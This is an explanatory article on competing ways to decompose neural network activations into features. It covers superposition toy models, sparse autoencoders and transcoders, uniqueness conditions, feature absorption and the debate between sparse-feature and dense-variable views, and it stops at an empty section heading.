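# Competing feature decompositions of small neural networks

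## What a feature decomposition is and why it need not be unique

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant called a bias to each result, and often applies a simple nonlinear function. One such function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is the layer's activation vector, and each position in the list is a neuron.

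Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every weight and activation, but these are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithm inside a trained network, therefore rewrite activation vectors in terms of other variables, called features. A feature usually has a direction in activation space and a value for each input. For example, a feature in an image network might represent dog fur and take a large value when fur is visible. A set of feature directions is called a dictionary. A feature decomposition consists of a dictionary and the value of each feature on each input.

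Several decompositions of the same network may reconstruct its activations perfectly but differ in how many features they contain and what those features represent. Researchers disagree about which decomposition, if any, matches what the network computes. Much of their evidence comes from toy networks, because the people who build them know all of the training data and sometimes the mechanism too.

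Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, write the basic assumption as a weighted sum. If a is an activation vector with d entries, then

a = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₖfₖ = Fc

where f₁ to fₖ are the feature directions, the matrix F holds them as its columns, and c lists their values on this input. The number of non-zero entries in c is the L0 of the input, which researchers usually average over many inputs. A sparse feature is zero on most inputs and a dense feature is non-zero on most. Hänni and colleagues sort methods by whether they suppose few features (k at most d) or many (k at least d, with only a handful active at a time).

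### Four inputs and three exact decompositions

In this example, a layer has two neurons and four possible inputs: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. The table gives their activation vectors and three ways to decompose them.

| Input | Activation vector | Two signed axes | Four one-sided directions | Four corner directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red square | (1, 1) | colour +1, shape +1 | red 1, square 1 | red-square 1 |
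| Red circle | (1, −1) | colour +1, shape −1 | red 1, circle 1 | red-circle 1 |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) | colour −1, shape +1 | blue 1, square 1 | blue-square 1 |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | colour −1, shape −1 | blue 1, circle 1 | blue-circle 1 |
| Dictionary size | | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| L0 | | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The signed axes are (1, 0) for colour and (0, 1) for shape. Both are dense because their values are never zero. The one-sided dictionary splits each axis into two directions, with red at (1, 0), blue at (−1, 0), square at (0, 1) and circle at (0, −1). Each is active on half of the inputs. The corner dictionary uses the four activation vectors themselves as directions, each active on only one of the four inputs. All three decompositions reconstruct the activations exactly.

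Suppose now that each combination occurs once in the training data. Each corner direction then corresponds to one training example, so "red-square" could also be called "example 1". A feature that stands for one whole training example is a datapoint feature. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) found small networks organised around such features when training data were scarce. A generalising feature stands for a property that many examples share, including examples outside the training set. When all four combinations are in the training set, there is no unseen case that could distinguish the two kinds of feature. If the blue circle were missing, the colour and shape axes could still represent it, at (−1, −1), but the three remaining corner directions could not, because no sum of them with non-negative values reaches that point.

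### A toy network behind the four points

The example so far consists of points on a plane. To see how a network could produce them, it helps to have the model that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, named the "ReLU output" model:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature that the experimenter has put into the data. W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n. It compresses x into the hidden vector h, which is the activation vector to decompose. Column i of W is the direction along which h carries feature i. The transpose Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped) estimates each feature by taking the dot product of h with the corresponding column of W. The bias b shifts every estimate, and a negative bias pushes small spurious estimates below zero, where the ReLU sets them to zero. Training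 adjusts W and b to bring the output x′ close to x by minimising the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over features and inputs, where the weight Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts.

Elhage and colleagues set each xᵢ to zero with probability S and otherwise drew it uniformly between 0 and 1, so a higher S makes the features sparser. Because they generated x themselves, they knew the true features and could compare the trained network against them. When the features were sparse enough, the network represented more of them than h has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

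This model can represent the four points with so few weights that we can choose them by hand. The input x has four entries, for red, blue, square and circle, each 1 or 0. The columns of W are the one-sided directions, and b is zero. A red square enters as (1, 0, 1, 0) and produces h = (1, 1). The readings Wᵀh are (1, −1, 1, −1), and the ReLU turns them into (1, 0, 1, 0), the original input. The model also reconstructs the other three inputs exactly. We call the model with these weights the tag network.

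An object network can have the same form and the same hidden width. Its input has one entry per object, so a red square is encoded as (1, 0, 0, 0). The columns of W are the corner directions, and every entry of b is −1. The hidden vector for a red square is again (1, 1). The readings are (2, 0, 0, −2), the bias lowers them to (1, −1, −1, −3), and the ReLU returns (1, 0, 0, 0).

The tag network encodes colours and shapes in its weights, and the object network encodes whole objects. Both produce the same set of activation vectors, so nobody could tell from the vectors alone which network they came from.

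A causal intervention can distinguish the two. The experimenter changes an internal value while the network runs and observes the output. Suppose h is set to (0, 1), halfway between the red square and the blue square. The tag network outputs (0, 0, 1, 0), a square without a colour. In the object network, the readings after the bias are (0, −2, 0, −2), so every output is zero and no object appears. Researchers use the same procedure on language models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a case in which a feature for Texas becomes active before a model answers "Austin". When experimenters replace that feature with one for California, the model answers "Sacramento".

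### Where the freedom comes from

The simplest source of non-uniqueness is a change of basis. Suppose a = Fc, and let R be any invertible matrix with k rows and k columns. R times its inverse is the identity, so

a = Fc = F(RR⁻¹)c = (FR)(R⁻¹c)

The columns of FR are a new dictionary and the entries of R⁻¹c are the new values, but every activation vector is unchanged.

In the example, a 45-degree rotation R turns the two signed axes into the diagonals (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. The red square now has the values (√2, 0), the blue circle (−√2, 0), the blue square (0, √2) and the red circle (0, −√2). Both original features were active on every input, but only one of the new features is active on each. The layer did not change, so density here depends as much on the choice of axes as on the network. Splitting each diagonal into its two opposite directions, as the one-sided dictionary does with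 colour and shape, gives the four corner directions up to length.

Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for those who expect few features, cannot determine which axes to use here. It looks for the directions along which the data vary most, but these four points vary equally in every direction. The colour and shape axes therefore do no better than the diagonals or any other perpendicular pair.

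Dictionaries with more directions than dimensions also allow several codes for the same vector, because some of their directions cancel. In the one-sided dictionary, red plus blue is (0, 0), so adding 5 to both values doesn't change the sum. Limiting the number of active features rules out some of these codes. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition for uniqueness in terms of a dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds 2s, no vector has two different codes with at most s non-zero values. With two active features, the spark would have to exceed 4, but the one-sided dictionary has a spark of 2 because blue is minus red. A red square still has only one code with at most two active features, because values may not be negative.

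But that settles only the values for a given dictionary. The corner dictionary passes the same test with one active feature, and the test gives no basis for choosing between corners and one-sided directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the values can remain ambiguous even when the dictionary is perfectly stable, and that there are more ambiguities when the dictionary must also be learned from data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews results that guarantee recovery of the true directions, each under assumptions about how the data arose or what access the investigator has. A good reconstruction does not show that a trained network meets those assumptions.

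### How researchers obtain dictionaries

In a real network F and c are both unknown, and the usual tool for estimating them is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small auxiliary network that takes in an activation vector and tries to give the same vector back through a bottleneck of sparsely active features. In the version that Hänni and colleagues set out, rewritten here for column vectors, the SAE computes

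c = ReLU(Ea + e) and â = Dc

with an encoder matrix E, a bias e and a dictionary D of unit-length directions. Training minimises the squared distance between a and â plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the values in c. The penalty stands in for L0, which is awkward to minimise directly because it jumps from 0 to 1.

An SAE's design limits which decompositions it can find. This SAE uses a ReLU, which cannot output negative numbers, so it could return the one-sided directions or the corners but not the two signed axes. Some variants allow negative values. The size of an SAE's dictionary also affects which features it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the dictionaries of other SAEs and found that features from a larger dictionary often break up into combinations of features from a smaller one,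 which is evidence against treating the larger dictionary's features as indivisible.

A transcoder has much the same architecture as an SAE, but it reads a layer's input and predicts the layer's output. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image-generating model, trained SAEs and transcoders with identical architectures. The SAEs reconstructed the layer's output from that same output, while the transcoders predicted it from the layer's input. At equal L0, the transcoders did as well or slightly better. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) argues that changing the target mattered more than it seemed to at the time, because an SAE models what a layer represents and a transcoder models what the layer computes.

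Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders can return different dictionaries for the same layer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested both on a network whose layer output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and the average cosine similarity between its directions and the true ones was about 53% higher. A layer that is sparse by design is a favourable case for both methods, so the result is better evidence of how they compare than of how well either would work on an ordinary network.

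### Four senses of "valid"

People who call a decomposition valid, or faithful, may mean any of four things.

They may mean that it reconstructs the activations. An SAE is trained to meet this standard, and all three accounts of the four points meet it with zero error, as do the diagonals. Olah considers the standard forgiving because features that explain the activations and make sense to a reader are a fair guide to what a layer contains, even if they are a poor basis for explaining what the network computes next.

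People who say a feature decomposition works may mean that it reproduces the network's outputs. To test this, researchers replace the original vector with the one rebuilt from the features, run the rest of the network and compare the outputs. An exact reconstruction passes automatically on the inputs it covers. Real reconstructions leave some error, and the size of that error doesn't determine its effect on the outputs. An error along a direction that the later weights multiply by zero has no effect, while an error of the same size along another direction may change the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that matching outputs can only support conclusions that differences in output could have overturned.

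The demanding sense, mechanistic faithfulness, requires the description to follow the network's own steps. As Olah notes, many sorting algorithms put a list in the same order, and a replacement that gives the right results may reach them by different steps. Shi and colleagues require a faithful account to predict what happens, both inside the network and at its output, under changes it was not fitted to. For example, a corner account of the tag network handles all four inputs, but it treats the features as whole objects, so it gives no reason to expect the square without a colour that the network outputs under the intervention at (0, 1). The same intervention does not decide between the signed and the one-sided accounts. The tag network computes red as ReLU(h₁) and blue as ReLU(−h₁), where h₁ is the first entry of h, and this can be described as a single colour variable with two readings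 or as two variables that share a line. Some researchers hope to identify the steps more directly through parameter decomposition, which splits the weights rather than the activations into parts, with only a few needed on any one input.

Or they may mean that people can interpret it. "Red", "square" and "red square" are easy to interpret. "Red square minus blue circle" is not, though it describes a diagonal as exact as the others. Interpretability is useful, but it is weak evidence for the other three. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, considers a code with one neuron for each pair of colour and shape. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict a label, would easily find "red" in this code, although in his view the code has no red feature. The first neuron of the object network would pass such a probe too. Shi and colleagues cite a more worrying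 result: SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points during training scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, including some that grade how well a verbal description predicts a feature's activity.

### One network, several descriptions

The change-of-basis argument can also be made by altering the network. Elhage and colleagues imagine applying an invertible matrix M to a layer's activations and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow. The outputs stay the same for every input, but the activation vectors and the meaning of each neuron change. Elhage and colleagues describe a layer that can be transformed this way as having no privileged basis. An activation function such as ReLU, applied to each neuron separately, breaks this symmetry and makes the neuron axes a privileged basis, though features still need not align with them.

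That version yields two networks that compute the same function. Training a network twice from different random starts may also yield two networks that solve the same task by different means. Disagreement between two accounts could then be harmless, since each might be right about its own network. The dispute here is narrower, because it concerns several descriptions that all fit a single network with fixed weights and activations.

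Researchers have taken four positions on how to decompose a network's activations into features. On the sparse-feature view, a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, and only a few are active on any input. On the dense-variable view, a few variables that are active on nearly every input carry out the computation, and a long list of sparse features splits these variables into pieces. On the datapoint view, at least some networks compute with stored training examples, and their activations look orderly only when plotted example by example. Researchers who hold the fourth view doubt that any single dictionary of features is enough, because different circuits in one network may read the same activation vector along different and incompatible sets of directions.

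## The case for many sparse features, and whether the sparsest description is the right one

The sparse-feature view starts from the observation that most things occur rarely. Few image patches contain a dog's head, and few words refer to any one person. A layer could therefore represent far more of these things than it has dimensions, as long as few of them appear at once. Toy networks show that training can produce this arrangement. The evidence is much less favourable to the separate claim that searching for the sparsest description finds the features a network uses.

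### Superposition in networks with known features

Elhage and colleagues trained the ReLU output model on five features of differing importance. The model compresses its input features into a smaller hidden layer, here with two dimensions, and then reconstructs them. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and left out the other three. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, the network represented four of them as two antipodal pairs, with the directions in each pair exactly opposite. At 90%, it represented all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

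The ReLU makes this possible. Without it the network is linear, and its loss behaves like

L ∼ Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Iᵢ is its importance. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum runs over all pairs of different features and measures interference, the false signal that feature i produces in the reading for feature j. A linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU, and with only feature i active at full strength, each interference term becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)². Negative interference then costs nothing, and a negative bias can cancel a small amount of positive interference.

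Hand-picked weights show how a pentagon can work. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their unit vectors have a dot product of 0.31. For directions that are not neighbours, it is −0.81. Suppose every column of W has a squared length of 1.45 and every bias is −0.45. If one feature has the value 1 and the others are 0, its output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. Its neighbours get 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the ReLU sets the negative values of the other two to 0, so the output is exact. If the feature's value is 0.5 instead, its output is only 0.28. Training has to balance such errors against the benefit of representing more features.

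Sparsity matters because this arithmetic assumes that one feature is active at a time. The total loss is a weighted sum of the losses for inputs with zero active features, one active feature, two active features and so on. As S, the probability that a feature is zero, approaches 1, inputs with several active features become too rare to contribute much to the total.

The switch between arrangements is abrupt. Elhage and colleagues studied the smallest possible case, two features and one hidden dimension, where the network can drop either feature or store the two in opposite directions. They calculated the loss of each option and found that the curves cross, so the best option changes suddenly as sparsity or importance varies. Trained networks showed the same jump. The pentagon of five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, can also collapse when one feature is made rarer.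 Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it and arranged the remaining four as antipodal pairs.

Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied in a larger model with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions. The fractions clustered at values corresponding to regular shapes: 1/2 for an antipodal pair, 2/5 for a pentagon, and 3/4 for a tetrahedron. They thought this geometry might be partly specific to the toy model.

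Networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. The same researchers trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Computing one absolute value takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the features were dense, the networks used each neuron for a single feature. As the features became sparser, the networks used more of their neurons for several features each and still computed useful approximations.

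Elhage and colleagues had good grounds for calling superposition in these models "a real, observed phenomenon". They knew the features in the data and could read each feature's direction from a column of W, and the loss required the network to output each feature separately. They did not have to infer the pentagon by fitting a dictionary to the activations. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced core results. Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how much carries over to large networks, although they thought that superposition itself was likely to.

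Even in these models, the features in the data and the features in the network can differ. When two features a and b always occur together and the network lacks room for both, it represents (a + b)/√2 and ignores their difference. Elhage and colleagues tested three such pairs. The network represented all six features separately when they were active on less than about 5% of inputs, but merged every pair when they were active on 25% to 50%. So an experimenter who knows how the data was generated must still look at the weights to learn what the network represents.

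### How sparsity can fix the dictionary

A change of basis turns any dictionary into another that reconstructs the activations equally well. Sparsity can remove nearly all of this freedom. Suppose a dictionary has k features and at most s of them are active on any input, with s smaller than k. An invertible matrix that mixes the features will usually turn a code with s active features into one with many more. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that the only invertible matrices that keep every such code at s or fewer active features are those that reorder and rescale the features.

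Their main theorem extends this to dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, provided that any 2s of the directions are linearly independent (the spark condition). Given enough varied examples with at most s active features each, any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces them exactly under the same limit must match the original up to order and scale. The theorem does not assume that the other dictionary satisfies the spark condition.

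The proof is short when s is 1. It uses k examples, one along each feature's direction in the original dictionary. A rival code with one active feature per example must place each example along one of its own directions. Two examples cannot share a rival direction, because two original directions would then be parallel, which the spark condition rules out. The k examples therefore use all k rival directions, so each rival direction lies along an original one.

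For larger s, the theorem needs many more examples. Hillar and Sommer show that if the values are random, s + 1 examples for every possible set of s active features are enough. With 3,200 features and 20 active at a time, that comes to about 10⁵³ examples. The theorem doesn't show that this many are necessary, and practical methods may need far fewer, but no real dataset comes close to that size.

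Hillar and Sommer also describe an encouraging experiment on photographs. Sparse coding of small image patches usually finds Gabor functions, which are localised stripes at particular orientations. Researchers compressed the patches to half their dimensions with a random matrix, then ran sparse coding on the result. The learned directions looked like noise, but the stripes reappeared when the researchers correlated the sparse codes with the original patches. Sparse coding had recovered the codes from compressed data without access to the matrix, which is roughly what people hope an SAE will do with a layer in superposition.

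The theorem applies only when a sparse dictionary produced the data and the rival dictionary reconstructs the data exactly, and it compares only dictionaries with the same k and the same s. It identifies the dictionary that produced a set of vectors, but it does not establish that the later layers of a network read those vectors along the same directions.

### What the guarantee covers in the pentagon

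A pentagon's directions have spark 3, because no two of them are parallel and any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. The general guarantee requires the spark to exceed twice the number of active features, so here it covers only one active feature at a time.

Choosing the sparsest code fails with two active features, even when their values cannot be negative. If the directions are numbered 1 to 5 around the pentagon, directions 2 and 5 are the neighbours of direction 1, and their sum is 0.62 times direction 1. An input with features 2 and 5 at full strength therefore produces the same hidden vector as an input with feature 1 alone at 0.62. The sparsest code for this vector uses only feature 1, which is wrong if the input contained the other two.

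Such collisions happen fairly often at the sparsity where the pentagon first appeared. If each of five independent features is active on 10% of inputs, about a fifth of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on 5% of inputs, the share is about a tenth.

The network makes the same mistake as the sparsest code. The hidden vector is the same in both cases, so the network's output must be the same too. With the hand-picked weights above, the network outputs 0.45 for feature 1 and zero for every other feature. The sparsest code therefore correctly identifies which feature appears in the network's output, even though it misdescribes the input.

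Elhage and colleagues found antipodal pairs over a wide range of sparsity. These pairs fail the spark condition even for one active feature, as red and blue do in the one-sided dictionary. With such pairs, codes with one active feature are unique only if values cannot be negative, which the theorem does not assume.

### When the sparsest features are combinations

In the four-point example, a method that reconstructs the points exactly and minimises L0 will choose the corner features, with an L0 of 1, over colour and shape, with an L0 of 2. Because the object and tag networks have identical activation vectors, the method must choose the corner features for both, although they are right only for the object network.

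Composed features, such as "red square", are not always sparser. Suppose a layer represents two independent groups of features, such as colours and shapes, with s features active in each group. A factored dictionary, with separate colours and shapes, needs 2s active features. In a composed dictionary, with one feature for each pair, s² pairs have both parts present.

| Active in each group (s) | Factored (2s) | Composed (s²) |
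| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 |

The composed code is sparser when s = 1, the two codes are equally sparse when s = 2, and the factored code is sparser for larger s. For larger groups, factoring also needs a smaller dictionary. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 factored features or 100 composed ones, so an SAE with room for only 50 features could not learn a separate feature for every pair.

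The count assumes that a composed feature is active whenever both of its parts are present. Suppose red, green, square and circle are all present at equal strength. A composed code can use all four pairs at half strength, or just red-square and green-circle at full strength. Both give the same sum, but the second uses only two features. If a search can choose the pairing, composed features can therefore remain sparser well beyond s = 2. An ordinary SAE is less likely to find such a code because its encoder calculates each feature's value separately and has no obvious basis for picking two pairs when all four match the activation vector equally well.

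Critics of methods that look at one layer's activations in isolation conclude that a network's own representation need not have the lowest L0. Later layers may read colour and shape separately even when composed features are sparser, or use the combinations even when factored features are sparser, because the combinations are more convenient for their next computation. Someone who already knew that the network used a product of two colours and two shapes could build this into the method, but in a real network that structure still has to be discovered.

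### Autoencoders that learn the combinations

Researchers have tested this with the ReLU output model, using four input features and two hidden dimensions. The features came in two pairs, and each input contained one feature from each pair, much as an object has one colour and one shape. The trained network gave each pair its own axis, with the pair's two features in opposite directions. The researchers then trained SAEs on the hidden vectors.

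In one version, the two active features always had the same strength, which varied from input to input. The SAEs mostly learned diagonal directions that combined the two. Of five SAEs trained with the same settings, only one found any original feature. Changing the learning rate or sparsity penalty did not reliably fix the problem.

Commenters objected that the SAEs had not failed. When the strengths are equal, every hidden vector lies on a diagonal, so the diagonals are the natural description of the data. An SAE is not given the network's inputs, and nothing in its training data distinguishes the axes the experimenters had in mind. The experimenters accepted this criticism.

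In another version, the strengths varied independently, so the hidden vectors filled a square. Both the axes and the diagonals now need two active features for almost every vector, so L0 is about the same for both. The SAEs nevertheless learned the diagonals even more consistently. This is because the penalty used in place of L0 is the sum of the feature values. For a point (x, y) with values between 0 and 1, the axes give a sum of x + y, which averages 1. The diagonals give √2 times the larger of x and y, which averages 0.94, so their penalty is about 6% lower.

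In their objection, the commenters defend the SAE well as a description of activations, but they also concede that activations alone may not reveal which axes a network uses. In this network the axes are known because the loss requires four separate outputs and the columns of W produce them.

### Feature absorption

A sparsity penalty can also distort hierarchical features. Every dog is an animal, so a text about dogs activates both "dog" and "animal". In what is called feature absorption, an SAE can use one fewer active feature by building "animal" into its dog feature and turning off its animal feature whenever a dog is present. Researchers first noticed this in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma language models, where a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" did not activate on the word "short".

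*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reproduces the effect with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. There is no superposition, and the SAE has exactly four features to learn, so the task should be easy. Feature 0 was active on 25% of samples and the others on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. In the next test, feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, still on 5% of samples. The table gives the values of the two affected SAE features.

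| True features present | SAE feature for 0 | SAE feature for 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 alone | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1.42 |

A short calculation shows why the SAE does this. Let f₀ and f₁ be the true directions, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The SAE's direction for feature 1 becomes f₁ + δf₀, scaled to unit length. When both true features are active, the SAE can reconstruct their sum exactly by setting its feature for 0 to 1 − δ and its feature for 1 to √(1 + δ²). The penalty depends on the sum of these two values, which falls steadily from 2 with no absorption to √2 (about 1.41) with full absorption. Since reconstruction is exact for every δ, the reconstruction error does not counteract the lower penalty.

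Variation in strength weakens the effect without removing it. When the strength of feature 0 varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, the SAE feature for 0 was active at only 0.20 in a sample where both true features had the value 1. It was off when the true feature 0 dropped to 0.75. The experimenters also let feature 1 occur without feature 0 in 5% of its appearances. With a weak penalty, the SAE feature for 0 stayed active at 0.61 when both were present, but it was zero again when the penalty was four times as strong.

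Absorption is a clearer failure than the diagonals. The true features are perpendicular and sparse, and the SAE can learn them when they are sampled independently. A later layer that computes "animal" by taking the dot product with f₀ gets the same value whether or not a dog is present, but anyone monitoring the SAE's animal feature would see it switch off for dogs.

Forcing the encoder and decoder to share weights prevented absorption in these tests. Absorption depends on a difference between the two, because the encoder excludes feature 1 when it calculates the value for feature 0, while the decoder still uses the plain direction f₀. Absorption had also occurred with ten features in nine dimensions, and sharing weights recovered the correct directions there too, though the reconstruction error was no longer zero. The experimenters had not tried shared weights on a real language model.

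In the discussion of *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, one commenter called separate encoder and decoder weights a weird hack, but argued that SAEs for real models are much less sparse without them. The commenter added that the features found with separate weights are mostly interpretable and useful. The experimenter replied that extra sparsity is no advantage if it comes from absorption, and that some of a model's true features, such as "noun" or "verb", may be dense.

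### A test with 3,200 known features

These toy examples contain a handful of features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs at a scale closer to actual use. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation vector by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave every SAE the correct dictionary size, 3,200, and the correct target L0, 20. They then compared each true direction with the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary.

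The four types of SAE differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values for each input. BatchTopK fixes the number only on average over a batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction.

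In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the others recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. These percentages count every feature equally, but under the sampling rule that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore capture much of what happens on a typical input while missing most of the dictionary, especially the rare features.

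The results are consistent with the uniqueness theorem. Random directions in 100 dimensions almost certainly satisfy the spark condition for 20 active features, but the theorem applies only to exact reconstruction, and the three failing SAEs learned different directions that left about a third of the variance unexplained. TopK succeeded with equally common features, so the activations contained enough information to identify the dictionary.

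Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to its strict limit, which leaves less room for alternative codes. Their test assumed that features occur independently, but they also ran the four types on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features. At 20 active features, TopK's average best cosine similarity with the true features was 0.64, against 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. All four explained 77% to 90% of the variance.

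### Random directions and the defenders' replies

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues tested how informative these measures are by training SAEs in which part of the dictionary or the encoder stayed random. The table shows BatchTopK results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of a one-feature probe | Causal editing score |
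| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probe predicts a concept, such as a text's sentiment, from the single most useful SAE feature. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same. Automated interpretability ratings were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed near their starting points.

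Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs.

That caution is justified, because the comparison is less damaging than it first appears. A direction counted as "near random" if its cosine similarity with its starting direction was at least 0.8. It could therefore turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any target. So the SAE in the second row of the table had considerable room to learn, and its encoder was free to change. The SAEs with fully fixed parts did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Across three layers of two models, full training had a statistically significant advantage in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 for probing and 20 for editing.

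Some of the apparent ties are also uninformative. The editing score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts survive, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In a later layer of the same model, the fully trained SAE scored 0.51 and the random versions scored 0.49 to 0.51, so none of them edited much.

Another possible defence is that SAEs learn features in groups, so no single direction needs to match a concept. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by giving the probe five SAE features instead of one. The best partly random versions still scored only 3% to 8% lower than the fully trained ones. They add that a group-based account would undermine the usual practice of labelling and editing features one at a time.

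Other defenders accept that an SAE may divide a network's features in the wrong places but consider this tolerable. If the SAE finds "red square" and "red circle" where the network uses "red", an analyst can add their effects to recover that of "red". Knowing which concepts a layer represents would be valuable even without knowing exactly how the network separates them.

Critics reply that the same argument would justify using the original neurons, since they describe the activations exactly and every feature is some combination of them. The hard part is finding the right combinations, and if that requires studying what later layers do with the activations, the sparse dictionary alone has not solved the problem. Defenders answer that "red square" is far easier to understand than a list of neuron values. This is true, and it supports using SAEs to make activations readable, but it does not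 show that the sparsest features are the ones the network uses.

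## The case for a few dense variables

On the dense-variable view, some networks compute with a few variables that always have a value, much as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and volume. Those two numbers summarise a huge number of possible arrangements of molecules. Proponents say a sparse dictionary would split such variables into pieces that later layers never use. They argue mainly from three invented examples. Trained networks offer some support, though few experiments compare the dense and sparse accounts directly.

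### A network that draws animals

A hypothetical network draws any animal the user asks for. Its first thirty layers reduce the request to fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers turn those numbers into a picture. When the user asks for a giraffe, the drawing layers depend only on the fifty values that describe one, not on the concept "giraffe".

A researcher now trains an SAE on the drawing layers, using requests for far more than fifty kinds of animal. Proponents of the dense view expect it to find features such as "giraffe" and "elephant" and, with a larger dictionary, "fat giraffe". One active feature is enough to reconstruct a typical giraffe, whereas the network itself uses about fifty variables to represent it. The researcher might conclude that the layer stores hundreds of animals in superposition.

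That conclusion would miss that the drawing layers will draw a unicorn if an experimenter sets the fifty numbers to suitable values. They will do this even if the training data contained no unicorns and the first thirty layers can't produce those values. A list of known animals gives no reason to expect this.

The main reply is that the example has only one task, whereas a language model has many, most of them irrelevant to any given input. The height of an animal and the mood of a Latin verb, for example, rarely matter at the same time. An SAE has to divide one dictionary among all the tasks. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each with fifty variables and 1,000 common combinations of values. One feature per combination would take 100,000 dictionary entries. The variables would take 5,000, or 10,000 if each needs separate features for its positive and negative values. A dictionary of 16,384 entries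 could hold all the variables but not all the combinations. On this account, SAEs are useful because they separate the tasks, which are sparse, while leaving a dense code within each task.

But limited space does not guarantee this outcome. The sparsity penalty still favours one active feature over fifty, so an SAE might use its entries for specific combinations from common tasks and leave out those from rare tasks. When Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on 3,200 known features, the SAEs recovered mostly the common ones.

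Defenders also cite evidence that SAEs do more than pick up clusters in the training data. One group trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, a small language model, and on a copy with randomised weights. Most features from the random network had no obvious pattern, and the best ones responded to a single token (a word or part of a word). When the group randomised everything except the input embeddings, some features responded to related words such as "make" and "making". Text alone was therefore not enough to produce the trained model's features. This doesn't settle the animal example, where training produced the fifty variables and the clusters appear because the SAE describes those variables one animal at a time.

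### A curve in ten dimensions

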